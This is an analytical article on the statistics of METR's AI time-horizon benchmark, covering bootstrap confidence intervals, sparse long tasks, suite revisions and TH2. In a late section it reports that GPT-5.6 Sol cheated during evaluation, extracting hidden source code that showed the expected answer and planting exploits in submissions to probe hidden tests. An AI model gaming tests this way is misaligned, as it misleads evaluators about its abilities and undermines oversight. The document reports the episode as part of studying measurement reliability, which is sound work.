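| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1.1, January 2026 | 60 min | 32–106 min | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | TH1.1, January 2026 | 101 min | 58–170 min | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| o3 | TH1.1, January 2026 | 121 min | 74–201 min | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | TH1.1, January 2026 | 214 min | 117–480 min | 4.1 | 2.2 |
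| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1, January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1, corrected | about 12 h | 5.3–66 h | 12.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | TH1.1, corrected | at least 16 h | 8.5–55 h | 6.5 | at most 3.4 |

The intervals are narrowest for models with horizons of about one to two hours, where the upper bound is roughly three times the lower. They are somewhat wider for the two versions of GPT-4, for which Kwa and colleagues point to a gap in the suite between SWAA tasks, which mostly take 2 to 15 seconds, and HCAST tasks, which mostly take more than 4 minutes.

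For models with long time horizons, almost all the extra width of the interval is above the estimate. The estimate is never more than 2.7 times the lower bound, even for Claude Opus 4.6. The upper bound rises from 1.7 times the estimate for o3 on TH1.1 to 5.5 times for Claude Opus 4.6.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the width of the Claude Opus 4.6 interval to the benchmark being nearly saturated, meaning the best models already succeed on most of its tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. A month after releasing TH1.1, METR (2026) also described it as nearly saturated in its progress report for February.

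Claude Mythos Preview has a longer horizon than Claude Opus 4.6 but a narrower interval, probably because its success curve is steeper. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.84, compared with 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. The narrower interval doesn't make its upper end reliable. When METR added the model in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1.

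### What the upper bound means

The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.6 is 66 hours because only 2.5% of the refitted curves have a horizon longer than that. Those are the curves that predict more than 50% success on a 66-hour task. The original curve, with a slope of 0.6, predicts 27% success on a task of that length.

This condition is nearly the same as Fieller's. If the errors in the refitted line are roughly normal and its slope is almost always positive, the bootstrap percentiles approximate Fieller's limits. This is why the published intervals are lopsided as the theory predicts, although METR never uses Fieller's formula.

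The published numbers also show how much the uncertainty grows beyond the data. The original curve for Claude Opus 4.6 predicts 62% success at the lower bound of 5.3 hours, which is 0.49 above zero in log-odds. At the upper bound of 66 hours, the predicted log-odds are 1.01 below zero. Both values are about 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the curve is about twice as uncertain at 66 hours as at 5.3 hours.

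When METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, it thought the upper bound of 20 hours 25 minutes reflected a lack of long tasks rather than the model's actual ability. It would have been surprised by a horizon above 20 hours. It based this judgment on its experience using the model, the model's performance on particular tasks, including some outside the suite, and other benchmarks.

In a note on the limitations of time horizons the following month, METR wrote that "we mean those error bars". Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR could stand by the interval and still doubt its upper end, because the interval contains the values that the task suite alone can't rule out, and METR had other evidence against the highest ones. It had no comparable reason to dismiss the lower half, though someone who remembers only that the upper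 bound was too high could easily conclude that the estimate was too high as well.

### Coverage with about 80 families

Nobody can directly check how often the intervals contain the true horizons, because the true horizons are unknown. This rate, called the coverage, is easy to calculate for a simple average if the families are equal in size, their average success rates follow a normal distribution, and the bootstrap redraws only whole families.

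| Families | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 79 | 94.5% |
| 30 | 93.6% |
| 12 | 91.3% |
| 5 | 84.6% |

The shortfall would be negligible with 79 equally informative families, but tasks far from the horizon carry little information, so the effective number of families is smaller. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, from at most 31 families.

Redrawing tasks and runs within families widens the interval. In the example with 12 families of five, this would bring the coverage back to about 95%. METR didn't design the procedure to cancel one error with another, and the cancellation depends on the family sizes. For example, redrawing tasks adds no width for a family with only one task.

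The number of families also overstates how stable the average is when families differ in size. The earlier bucket has one family of 16 tasks and four single-task families. METR's square-root weights give the large family as much weight as the other four combined, so the five families give about as stable an average as 3.2 equally weighted ones. The large family is missing from about a third of bootstrap samples of this bucket. The problem is milder across the full suite, since the 74 families outside SWAA average only 2.2 tasks each.

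The method looks reasonably sound for averages within the range of the data. It is harder to judge for horizons near the edge of the suite, because they also depend on the slope. Unlike symmetric intervals, percentile intervals have the advantage there of coming out the same whether METR works in hours or in logarithms. An upper bound of 66 hours may come from a method with good coverage and still give little information about what Claude Opus 4.6 can do.

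### Draws with few long tasks

Suppose ten of the 79 families contain all the long tasks. A draw includes ten of these families on average, counting repeats, but about 2% of draws include four or fewer. Those draws are common enough to affect the ends of a 95% interval.

In such a draw, the shorter tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. If the model happens to do well on the few long tasks that remain, the slope becomes shallow and the horizon can be far beyond the longest task. If it does no worse on long tasks than on short ones, the slope is zero or has the wrong sign, and the horizon is infinite or meaningless. A percentile interval can tolerate a few of these failures, because their exact values don't matter as long as they rank above the upper bound. Once they make up more than 2.5% of the draws, the interval has no finite upper bound, much as Fieller's method gives no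 finite interval when g exceeds 1.

This part of the variation is somewhat artificial, because METR chooses the lengths of its tasks and would make sure to include long ones in a new suite. A bootstrap that drew separately from short, medium and long families would keep the mix of lengths roughly constant and probably give a lower upper bound. It would need to divide the families by length first, which is awkward when one family contains both short and long tasks.

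The bootstrap can also miss uncertainty, because it only resamples results from the original suite. If a model fails every run on the five longest tasks, it fails them in every bootstrap sample too. But a model that could do 45% of all tasks like these would have a 5% chance of failing all five, if the tasks are independent. Fitting one curve to both the shorter and longer tasks reduces this problem, provided the curve has the right shape.

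### Is a hand-built suite a random sample?

The bootstrap treats the families in the suite as a random sample from a larger collection, as Nguyen and Fithian do in their definition of the horizon. But METR writes some tasks, commissions others, and keeps the ones that pass its checks. It has no list of all software tasks to draw from.

METR describes the distribution its tasks are drawn from as "not super well-defined". Like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might be able to do in one or two years. It tries to make them equally fair to people and models, but accepts that there could still be selection bias. In TH1.1, METR added 73 HCAST tasks that weren't in the first suite but had since passed its quality checks. It removed 15 tasks from the first suite, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could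 easily game the task. METR concludes that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of having no rigid selection criteria.

Task selection can bias the horizon in either direction. Choosing tasks because current models fail them would make the estimated horizon shorter than the horizon on ordinary work. Including only tasks that a program can score could make it longer, because AI companies train their models extensively on such tasks. The bootstrap doesn't account for either bias, because it resamples only from the tasks that were selected.

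The interval is best read as showing how much the estimate would change if METR built another suite of the same size in the same way. The differences between existing task families are good evidence about that. They are weaker evidence about software work in general, which may vary more than tasks that one organisation has written or approved. An interval for that wider range of work would have to be wider.

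## How a few multi-hour tasks move the estimates

The tasks in TH1.1 take humans from about a second to 30 hours, but most are far shorter than the horizons of the newest models. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that the tasks driving its original estimates mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Beyond that length, a few tasks can change an estimate by hours.

### Tasks in each length bucket

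| Human time | Tasks in TH1.1 | Share of the suite | Tasks per doubling of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 minutes | 82 | 36% | 10 |
| 4 minutes to 8 hours | 115 | 50% | 17 |
| 8 to 16 hours | 26 | 11% | 26 |
| 16 to 30 hours | 5 | 2% | 6 |

The bucket from 8 to 16 hours contains 26 tasks, but many of their lengths are uncertain. METR rated the five RE-Bench tasks in it at a fixed eight hours and only estimated the lengths of most of the others. Some of the tasks may therefore belong in a neighbouring bucket.

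Estimates above 16 hours rest on very little data. Suppose a model always solves three of the five longest tasks and always fails the other two. Even if the five are a random sample of tasks that long, an exact 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate on such tasks runs from 15% to 95%. A model with a horizon well under 16 hours could produce that result, as could one with a horizon far above 30 hours.

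METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026 and, the same day, posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Mythos Preview was the last model METR added before it changed suites.

The original suite, TH1.0, had even less data in the range where most of the record horizons of 2025 fell, with only 14 tasks between one and four hours long.

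### The Claude 3.7 Sonnet case

*How to game the METR plot* (2025) argues that those 14 tasks can't support the conclusions people drew from the chart about investment, research priorities and the arrival of more powerful AI. Its main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original paper. The model succeeded about 60% of the time (give or take 15 percentage points) on tasks of one to two hours and failed every task of two to four hours. METR's fitted horizon for the model was 59 minutes.

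This looks odd because the model did better than 50% on tasks longer than its 50% horizon. The success rates by bucket would put the 50% crossing at about two hours, which is twice METR's estimate and outside its interval of 28 to 94 minutes. Failures on longer tasks had pulled the fitted curve below the 95% intervals for the buckets from 30 minutes to one hour and from one to two hours.

The two-to-four-hour bucket had only six tasks, most of them from cybersecurity contests in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. The post suggests that Anthropic had avoided training its model on such tasks because the same skills help real attackers. In that case, the zero would reflect the subject of the tasks more than their length.

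That explanation is a guess, and chance could account for much of the result without it. With a typical slope of 0.9, a model with a 59-minute horizon would succeed on about 27% of three-hour tasks, so it would fail six independent all-or-nothing tasks about 15% of the time. A model that succeeded on 39% of such tasks would still fail all six about 5% of the time. Most of the six tasks were of the same kind, which made failing all of them more likely than if they had been independent.

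The post also warns that, because the HCAST paper describes the topic of every task, an AI company could buy or generate training data on just those topics. Solving one or two more of the 14 tasks would then raise its model's horizon. The post argues that companies already concentrate on cybersecurity contests and machine learning engineering for commercial reasons, so the chart measures progress on the skills they are working hardest to improve. It doesn't accuse any company of deliberately training for the tasks.

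### Whether distant tasks can help

METR fits its estimate to every task in the suite, not only those 14. A commenter on the post recalculated the horizons by averaging success only over tasks close to each length. Each interval included every length at which that average could plausibly be 50%. These intervals were somewhat wider than METR's, and the growth over time looked similar. The commenter attributed METR's narrower intervals to the logistic curve, which uses results on much shorter and longer tasks to help estimate where success falls to 50%.

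The best-fitting curve always predicts the same weighted total of successes as the model achieved. If the slope is fixed in advance, that total alone determines the horizon, regardless of which tasks the model solved. *How to game the METR plot* found this empirically. It recalculated the horizons from each model's overall accuracy, using a slope of 0.7 for every model, and recovered much the same exponential trend.

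The post treats this as a weakness, since a model could fail the short tasks, pass the long ones and get the same horizon. Another commenter described it as harmless. If the tasks are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and models mostly solve the shorter ones, the horizon is close to the task length at the percentile that matches the model's success rate. A model that solves 75% of the tasks, for instance, has a horizon near the 75th percentile of task length.

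Both views depend on how well human time predicts success. The post argues that the relationship looks convincing only for the SWAA tasks, which take a few seconds. When a commenter removed them and plotted the average success rate on each remaining task against its length, success still fell by 7.6 percentage points with each doubling of length, compared with 7.2 for the whole suite. But length explained only 51% of the variation in success between tasks, down from 83%. A METR researcher replied that some drop is inevitable, because any predictor explains less when it covers a narrower range.

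The remaining half of the variation still matters for a horizon of an hour or more. It comes from things like subject matter, and it can leave a bucket of six tasks at 0% success when the next bucket is at 60%. Much shorter or longer tasks reduce the error from an unlucky bucket only if the curve has about the right shape. They seem to have done so for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since METR's estimate on the larger TH1.1 suite was 60 minutes.

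### The value of one task

If a suite has 14 tasks per doubling of task length, solving 14 more tasks roughly doubles a model's horizon, so each additional task adds about 5%.

Real results on TH1.0 are in the same region. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* gave the overall accuracy of o3 as 66%, GPT-5 as 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 as 75%. If those are shares of the 170 tasks, this is what each extra task was worth:

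| Change of model | Extra tasks solved | Change in horizon | Gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | about 7 | 94 to 138 minutes | 6% |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | about 8.5 | 138 to 289 minutes | 9% |

The commenter argued that a chart of plain accuracy would have made the same year look unimpressive. Neighbouring models also differ little on these figures. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Here, the difference between 10% and 20% is one or two tasks.

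A single task's result changes the estimate more when the longest tasks in the suite are close to the model's horizon, because the fitted curve then extends past the data. In the imaginary suite with 14 tasks per doubling, suppose the longest task is as long as the model's horizon. Changing that task from a failure to a success would raise the estimated horizon by about a quarter, five times the effect of the same change in a suite that extends well past the horizon.

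Claude Opus 4.5 may have gained from this. One commenter compared its success rates with the trend in earlier Claude Sonnet models within each range of task lengths. It was about a month ahead of the trend on tasks of two to four hours, on trend from four to eight hours, and about three months ahead from eight to sixteen. The commenter concluded that the model was one or two months ahead overall, while its fitted horizon implied 4.5 months. The comparison was by eye and each range held few tasks, so it is only suggestive. It does fit with the model's unusually shallow curve. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, because it did relatively well on the longest tasks.

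### Claude Opus 4.6 without the public tasks

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that AI companies can't train models on them. In TH1.1, 34 of the 228 tasks are public: 1 from SWAA, 28 from HCAST and all 5 from RE-Bench. Their public listings include a request that developers not use the tasks for training.

In March 2026, METR recalculated its horizons using only the private tasks. For most models, the 50% horizon rose or fell by no more than 5% to 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

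To find the cause, METR looked at the six public tasks that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had failed on at least one run.

| Public task | Source | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local research, "which does worse" | HCAST | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning for a small chat model | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Rust programming contests | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
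| Small scaling law | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
| Fixing an embedding | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |

On the four RE-Bench tasks, average success rose from 25% to 96.5%. The curve for Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6, predicts 56% success on eight-hour tasks. Across the four tasks, the model achieved the equivalent of 1.6 more successes than the curve predicts. METR attributes the gap between horizons of 7 and 12 hours almost entirely to RE-Bench.

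A sudden improvement on public tasks could mean that the model had seen them in training. METR asked Anthropic, which said it hadn't trained on any of them. METR also found that the model was particularly good at other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, involve optimising a program or a training process. METR thinks the scores are legitimate and that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

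This explanation seems more likely, but the public HCAST tasks can do little to confirm it. Claude Opus 4.5 already solved 26 of the 28 tasks on every run, so a newer model had almost no room to show suspicious gains.

The choice of tasks also changes how the model compares with its predecessors. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that a 12-hour horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. A horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes would have been about a fifth longer than GPT-5.2's. METR could reasonably have chosen either set of tasks before seeing the results, and both estimates lie inside the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

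Joel Becker, who works at METR, said in an interview quoted by Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from 14.5 hours (METR's figure before it corrected the curve fitting) to something like 8 or 20 hours. A drop to 8 hours would be 45%, more than METR got by removing all 34 public tasks. Becker was speaking off the cuff, and one task probably matters less than that, but three or four with similar results could easily have an effect that large.

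### An error bar that ran off the chart

In April 2026, other critics objected more broadly to how METR presents its results, complaining that the intervals were too wide to separate models that any user could tell apart. For example, the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable.

They blamed the shortage of long tasks, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to show why the total of 228 tasks is misleading. The model succeeded on 94% of its runs on tasks of 16 to 66 minutes. They argued that its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes therefore adds almost no information about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

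Results on short tasks would make the horizon estimate more reliable if the logistic curve fitted perfectly. In practice, METR's fit is sensitive to a few failures on very easy tasks, and counting those failures as successes cut one model's estimated horizon by a quarter. Short tasks can therefore change the estimate without making it more reliable.

The critics also objected that METR's chart stopped well below 66 hours, which cut off the top of the error bar for Claude Opus 4.6. That error bar extends much further above the estimate than below it. If horizons double every four months, going from 12 to 66 hours takes about ten months. Readers of the chart couldn't see that the data allowed for a model that far ahead of the trend.

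A METR researcher replied that the critics' word for the intervals, "egregious", was too strong. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models together, so the differences between models are generally more reliable than the separate intervals suggest. The researcher agreed that METR needed a better way to present this, conceded the point about long tasks, and said the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was beyond what TH1.1 could measure accurately.

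METR published the full interval, which appears when a reader hovers over the model's point. It also had good reasons to distrust the upper bounds of its recent intervals. But cropping the error bar makes the estimate look more precise than it is, without telling readers that the upper bound is doubtful. When people share the chart as an image, the full interval is missing.

### The cost of longer tasks

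The critics asked why METR, which has money, didn't just add tasks that take between 16 hours and five days.

Paying people to attempt 160-hour tasks would be expensive but not prohibitively so. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so each attempt would cost at least $8,000. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so 30 tasks would cost at least $960,000 and take 19,200 hours, or nearly ten years for one full-time programmer. If about half of the attempts failed, as in TH1.0, METR would get only about two usable times per task.

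Recruiting people may be harder than paying them. Lee expects that many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to spend several weeks on a test. METR's staff also say that money isn't the only obstacle. They spent several researcher-years collecting the human times for HCAST and RE-Bench, and that set is still incomplete.

The tasks are hard to design. Each has to be one coherent piece of work that a program can score, and a week of real work is seldom like that. It usually involves other people, and the goals may change. Lee adds that people may not agree afterwards on whether someone did the job well.

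METR's tasks are tidier than most work. It rates them on 16 kinds of messiness, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average score of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. A month-long task this tidy would be unusual, and success on it might be weak evidence of how AI would perform on ordinary month-long projects. One METR researcher expects the difficulty of making and timing tasks to grow exponentially with their length, while the value of the measurement falls. The researcher thinks maintaining time horizons in their original form will eventually stop being worthwhile.

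New tasks can also go out of date before they are ready. METR worked with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that Epoch AI believes would take an engineer weeks. Models had partly saturated the benchmark while it was still in development, and its tasks turned out not to be very representative of those in the existing suite.

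Estimating task lengths is a cheaper way to get long tasks, and METR already does this for most of its longest ones. METR has also considered training AI judges to make these estimates, which would remove the need for human attempts but make the hours on the chart less of a measurement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update, which extends the range again. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds tasks with estimated human times far longer than any in the original suite.

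## What happened when models were measured again on larger task suites

METR has changed its task suite twice, in January and November 2026. The first change gave several models a second estimate from a different set of tasks, which anyone can use to check the intervals METR had already published.

### What changed in TH1.1

When METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 of the 155 it kept. Of the changed tasks, 27 have a new definition, 13 have a new human time and 13 have both. The other 102 tasks it kept, a little under half of the new suite, are unchanged.

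The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on five of these, down from six, so all of the increase came from tasks with estimated lengths.

METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had TH1.0 estimates. Some of the others were no longer available, some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold. For seven of the 14, METR lists the old and new intervals side by side.

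| Model | TH1.0 horizon, minutes | TH1.1 horizon, minutes | Change | Change in old standard errors | Change in interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% | +0.2 | −40% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% | +1.2 | −1% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% | +0.8 | −19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% | +0.5 | −9% |
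| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% | +0.2 | −1% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% | −2.4 | +11% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% | −1.2 | +3% |

The last two columns use a logarithmic scale. The standard error is the width of the old interval divided by 3.92.

Six of the seven new estimates lie inside the old intervals. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower bound of 4.0.

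The time horizon estimates for both versions of GPT-4 fell and those for all five newer models rose, which makes progress since 2023 look faster on TH1.1. If the new suite had been harder or easier throughout, all the estimates would have moved in the same direction. One possible explanation is that the shorter tasks in TH1.1 are harder for AI than their human completion times suggest, and the longer ones are easier.

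The drop for GPT-4 may also look more dramatic than it is. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the TH1.1 results with a flexible curve and found that, among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. In that range, a small difference in measured ability can move the horizon by several minutes. METR's success curve uses a single slope for all task lengths, so its intervals can be too narrow there.

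### Which intervals narrowed

If every task were equally informative, 34% more tasks would narrow the intervals by about 14%. The number of families grew by a similar proportion, from at most 58 to 79, so allowing for families doesn't change this estimate much. For a model whose horizon depends mainly on the long tasks, increasing their number from 14 to 31 would narrow the interval by about a third.

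The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 narrowed even more. Its upper bound fell from 4.4 times the estimate (21 hours) to 2.3 times (12 hours). METR had suspected that the old upper bound was so high because there were too few long tasks, and the new interval supports this.

METR said the intervals for recent models were significantly tighter, but gave only Claude Opus 4.5 as an example. GPT-5 had the second-longest horizon of the seven models, and its interval was as wide as before relative to the estimate. Its horizon rose by 55%, which moved it closer to the length of the suite's longest tasks and probably offset the benefit of the extra tasks. The median change in width across the seven models was a 1% reduction.

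The intervals for GPT-4 became slightly wider. All 73 new tasks came from HCAST, so they did little to fill the gap between the SWAA and HCAST tasks. Both versions of GPT-4 now have horizons in that gap, at about three and a half minutes.

The narrower interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is also calculated as if the estimated lengths of 26 long tasks were exact. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in human completion times widens METR's intervals by 14%, about as much as the extra tasks should have narrowed them.

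METR soon needed more long tasks again. On 20 February 2026, about three weeks after releasing TH1.1, it added Claude Opus 4.6. The upper bound of that model's corrected interval is 12.5 times the lower, a wider range than Claude Opus 4.5 had on the old suite. Cotra wrote in March that estimates for the latest models were much noisier than in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February called for still longer tasks to extend the method to stronger models.

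### Separating new tasks from new software

METR switched its evaluation software from Vivaria to Inspect at the same time as it changed the tasks. The software supplies the scaffold and prompts, so either change could have caused a difference between the old and new horizons. To separate the two effects, METR ran three models on both task suites with both systems.

| Model | TH1.0 tasks, Vivaria | TH1.0 tasks, Inspect | TH1.1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1.1 tasks, Inspect |
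|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min (3–12) | 5 min (3–10) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min (32–90) | 57 min (30–101) |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min (72–192) | 119 min (73–201) |

On the TH1.1 tasks, the choice of software (Vivaria or Inspect) changed the horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 by no more than 3%. The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% with Vivaria and by 53% with Inspect, but barely changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

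Moving to Inspect lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the TH1.0 tasks but slightly raised it on the TH1.1 tasks, even though the two suites share 155 tasks. Chance variation between runs probably explains part of this difference. METR concludes that most of the change in its horizon estimates came from the new tasks and from this run-to-run noise, and that the move to Inspect contributed relatively little.

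METR also looked for individual tasks that worked differently in the two systems, because a difference might mean that it had set up a task wrongly. Only three tasks showed a statistically significant difference. If METR had tested all 170 tasks at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about eight or nine. Average scores were higher with Vivaria on 51 tasks and higher with Inspect on 31. If the tasks were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. METR attributes the imbalance to GPT-4o and o3, which did better with Vivaria across many tasks.

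The move from Vivaria to Inspect may help explain why the November version of GPT-4, whose horizon dropped by 57%, was the one model whose new estimate fell outside its old interval. On the TH1.0 tasks, GPT-4o lost 35% of its horizon from the move to Inspect alone. If the November version of GPT-4 lost the same share, its horizon would have fallen from 8.5 to 5.5 minutes before any change of tasks, and the new tasks would account for a further 35% drop from there. The March 2023 version also dropped by 35%, and Inspect can't be the cause because METR measured that version on the new tasks with Vivaria, before the model was withdrawn. This is only a plausible reading, since GPT-4o is a different model. If it is right, the miss is weak evidence about the bootstrap, which isn't designed to cover changes of scaffold.

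### How much the agreement proves

A 95% interval is meant to contain the true horizon, but a new estimate has errors of its own, so 95% is the wrong benchmark for the six out of seven. A new estimate from an entirely separate suite would fall outside the earlier interval more than 5% of the time. This would happen less often if the suites shared tasks, because an unusually easy task in both suites raises both estimates.

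A rough calculation of the size of these effects treats the horizon as an average over equally informative, independent tasks and splits the variance between tasks and runs in the same proportions as in the earlier GPT-5 example. The middle column gives the root-mean-square change between the two estimates.

| Tasks that behave the same in both suites | Typical change, in old standard errors | New estimates inside the old 95% interval |
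|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 86% |
| The 102 unchanged tasks | 1.0 | 96% |
| All 155 retained tasks | 0.7 | 99.5% |

The right figure for TH1.1 probably lies between those in the last two rows, since some of METR's 53 changes were more important than others. If the intervals are sound, nearly all the new estimates should therefore fall inside the old intervals. One miss in seven is still not very surprising, because if each estimate had a 96% chance of falling inside, at least one of seven independent estimates would miss about a quarter of the time.

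The sizes of the changes are more informative than a count of hits and misses. The root-mean-square change for the seven models was 1.2 old standard errors, a little more than the calculation predicts. Without the November version of GPT-4 it was 0.8, within the predicted range. So the bootstrap doesn't seem to greatly overstate or understate the uncertainty.

But this is a weak test. Even with independent errors, the root-mean-square change across seven models could easily be 50% above or below its expected value, and these errors aren't independent, because all seven models attempted the same tasks. The estimates for the five newer models all rose, and those for the two versions of GPT-4 both fell, so there may effectively have been only two or three separate comparisons. Intervals a third too narrow or a third too wide could have passed this test.

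Shared tasks can also hide a disagreement between old and new tasks. The 73 new tasks make up about a third of TH1.1, so if they alone implied a different horizon, the combined estimate would move only about a third of the way there on a logarithmic scale. If the retained tasks still put GPT-5 at 138 minutes, the new tasks alone would have to imply a horizon of about nine hours, nearly four times as long, to raise the combined estimate to 214 minutes. The real gap is probably smaller, because the new tasks include many long ones, which count for more than average in GPT-5's estimate. METR points out that its intervals for the doubling time describe a measurement with entirely new tasks, while TH1.0 and TH1.1 have many in common.

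Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon changed by only 11%, but the interval around the old estimate ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours. If horizons double every four months, that range covers 14 months of progress. The close match may be partly luck, since the old interval implied that much larger changes were likely, even with many tasks shared between the two suites.

A stronger test would be to fit horizons to the 73 added tasks alone and compare them with the TH1.0 estimates. METR has published its data for both suites, so other researchers could do this. The intervals would be wide, particularly for weaker models, because none of the added tasks came from SWAA. Agreement between two batches of HCAST tasks would also be weak evidence that a suite written by another organisation would give the same horizons.

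Disagreement would also be hard to interpret, because the true horizon may itself have changed. Nguyen and Fithian define it over a distribution of tasks, and METR thinks TH1.1 has a slightly different distribution of difficulty from TH1.0. If so, an old interval could be correct for the old distribution and still miss the new estimate. METR says updating the suite showed how important it is to define which tasks it wants to measure.

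### TH2 and week-long tasks

By mid-2026, task length was no longer the only problem with TH1.1. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. It also put exploits into intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold.

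More tasks of the same kind wouldn't remove the uncertainty about how to score suspicious runs. METR's reviewers make those scoring decisions before the bootstrap begins, and every resample uses them. A different policy on cheating could change the estimated horizon without much effect on the width of its confidence interval.

Kinniment and colleagues introduced TH2 in November, in a report on the capabilities most relevant to AI research and development. They say these capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers score. In another, models score philosophical arguments, but less well than people do.

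Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most human times in the new suite are estimates. In TH1.1, 29% were expert estimates. METR has therefore extended the range of its tasks by relying much more on estimates, whose errors the bootstrap doesn't account for. If the estimates for week-long tasks were all twice as long as they should be, horizons in that range would also be about twice as long as they should be, and the bootstrap interval would not reflect the error.

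The newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the frontier horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week falls within the TH1.1 intervals of two much earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours) and Claude Mythos Preview (8.5 to 55 hours). Results from the old suite were therefore consistent with either model having already reached the level METR later found in GPT-6 Astra.

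In principle, TH2 can test TH1.1's intervals better than TH1.1 could test the earlier ones. TH1.1 has no tasks over 30 hours, so all of TH2's tasks above that length are new, and results on them are close to independent evidence about the old upper bounds. But the old interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide that most new estimates would agree with it, including 10 hours and 50 hours.

Adding long tasks should also lower the upper bounds for the newest models, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5, if the tasks are much longer than the model's horizon. In the hypothetical suite with 14 tasks per doubling, the upper bound was still twice the estimate when the longest task was four times the horizon. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, such a suite would need tasks of up to 160 hours, or a month of full-time work.

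Scores on the open-ended tasks also vary with who does the scoring. Two researchers may disagree about whether an evaluation is good enough to use, whereas a program scores the same work the same way every time. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations good enough. Their ratings have nevertheless improved, from "clearly below the bar" for every model a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Faisal adds that there are few such tasks, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will get better at them.

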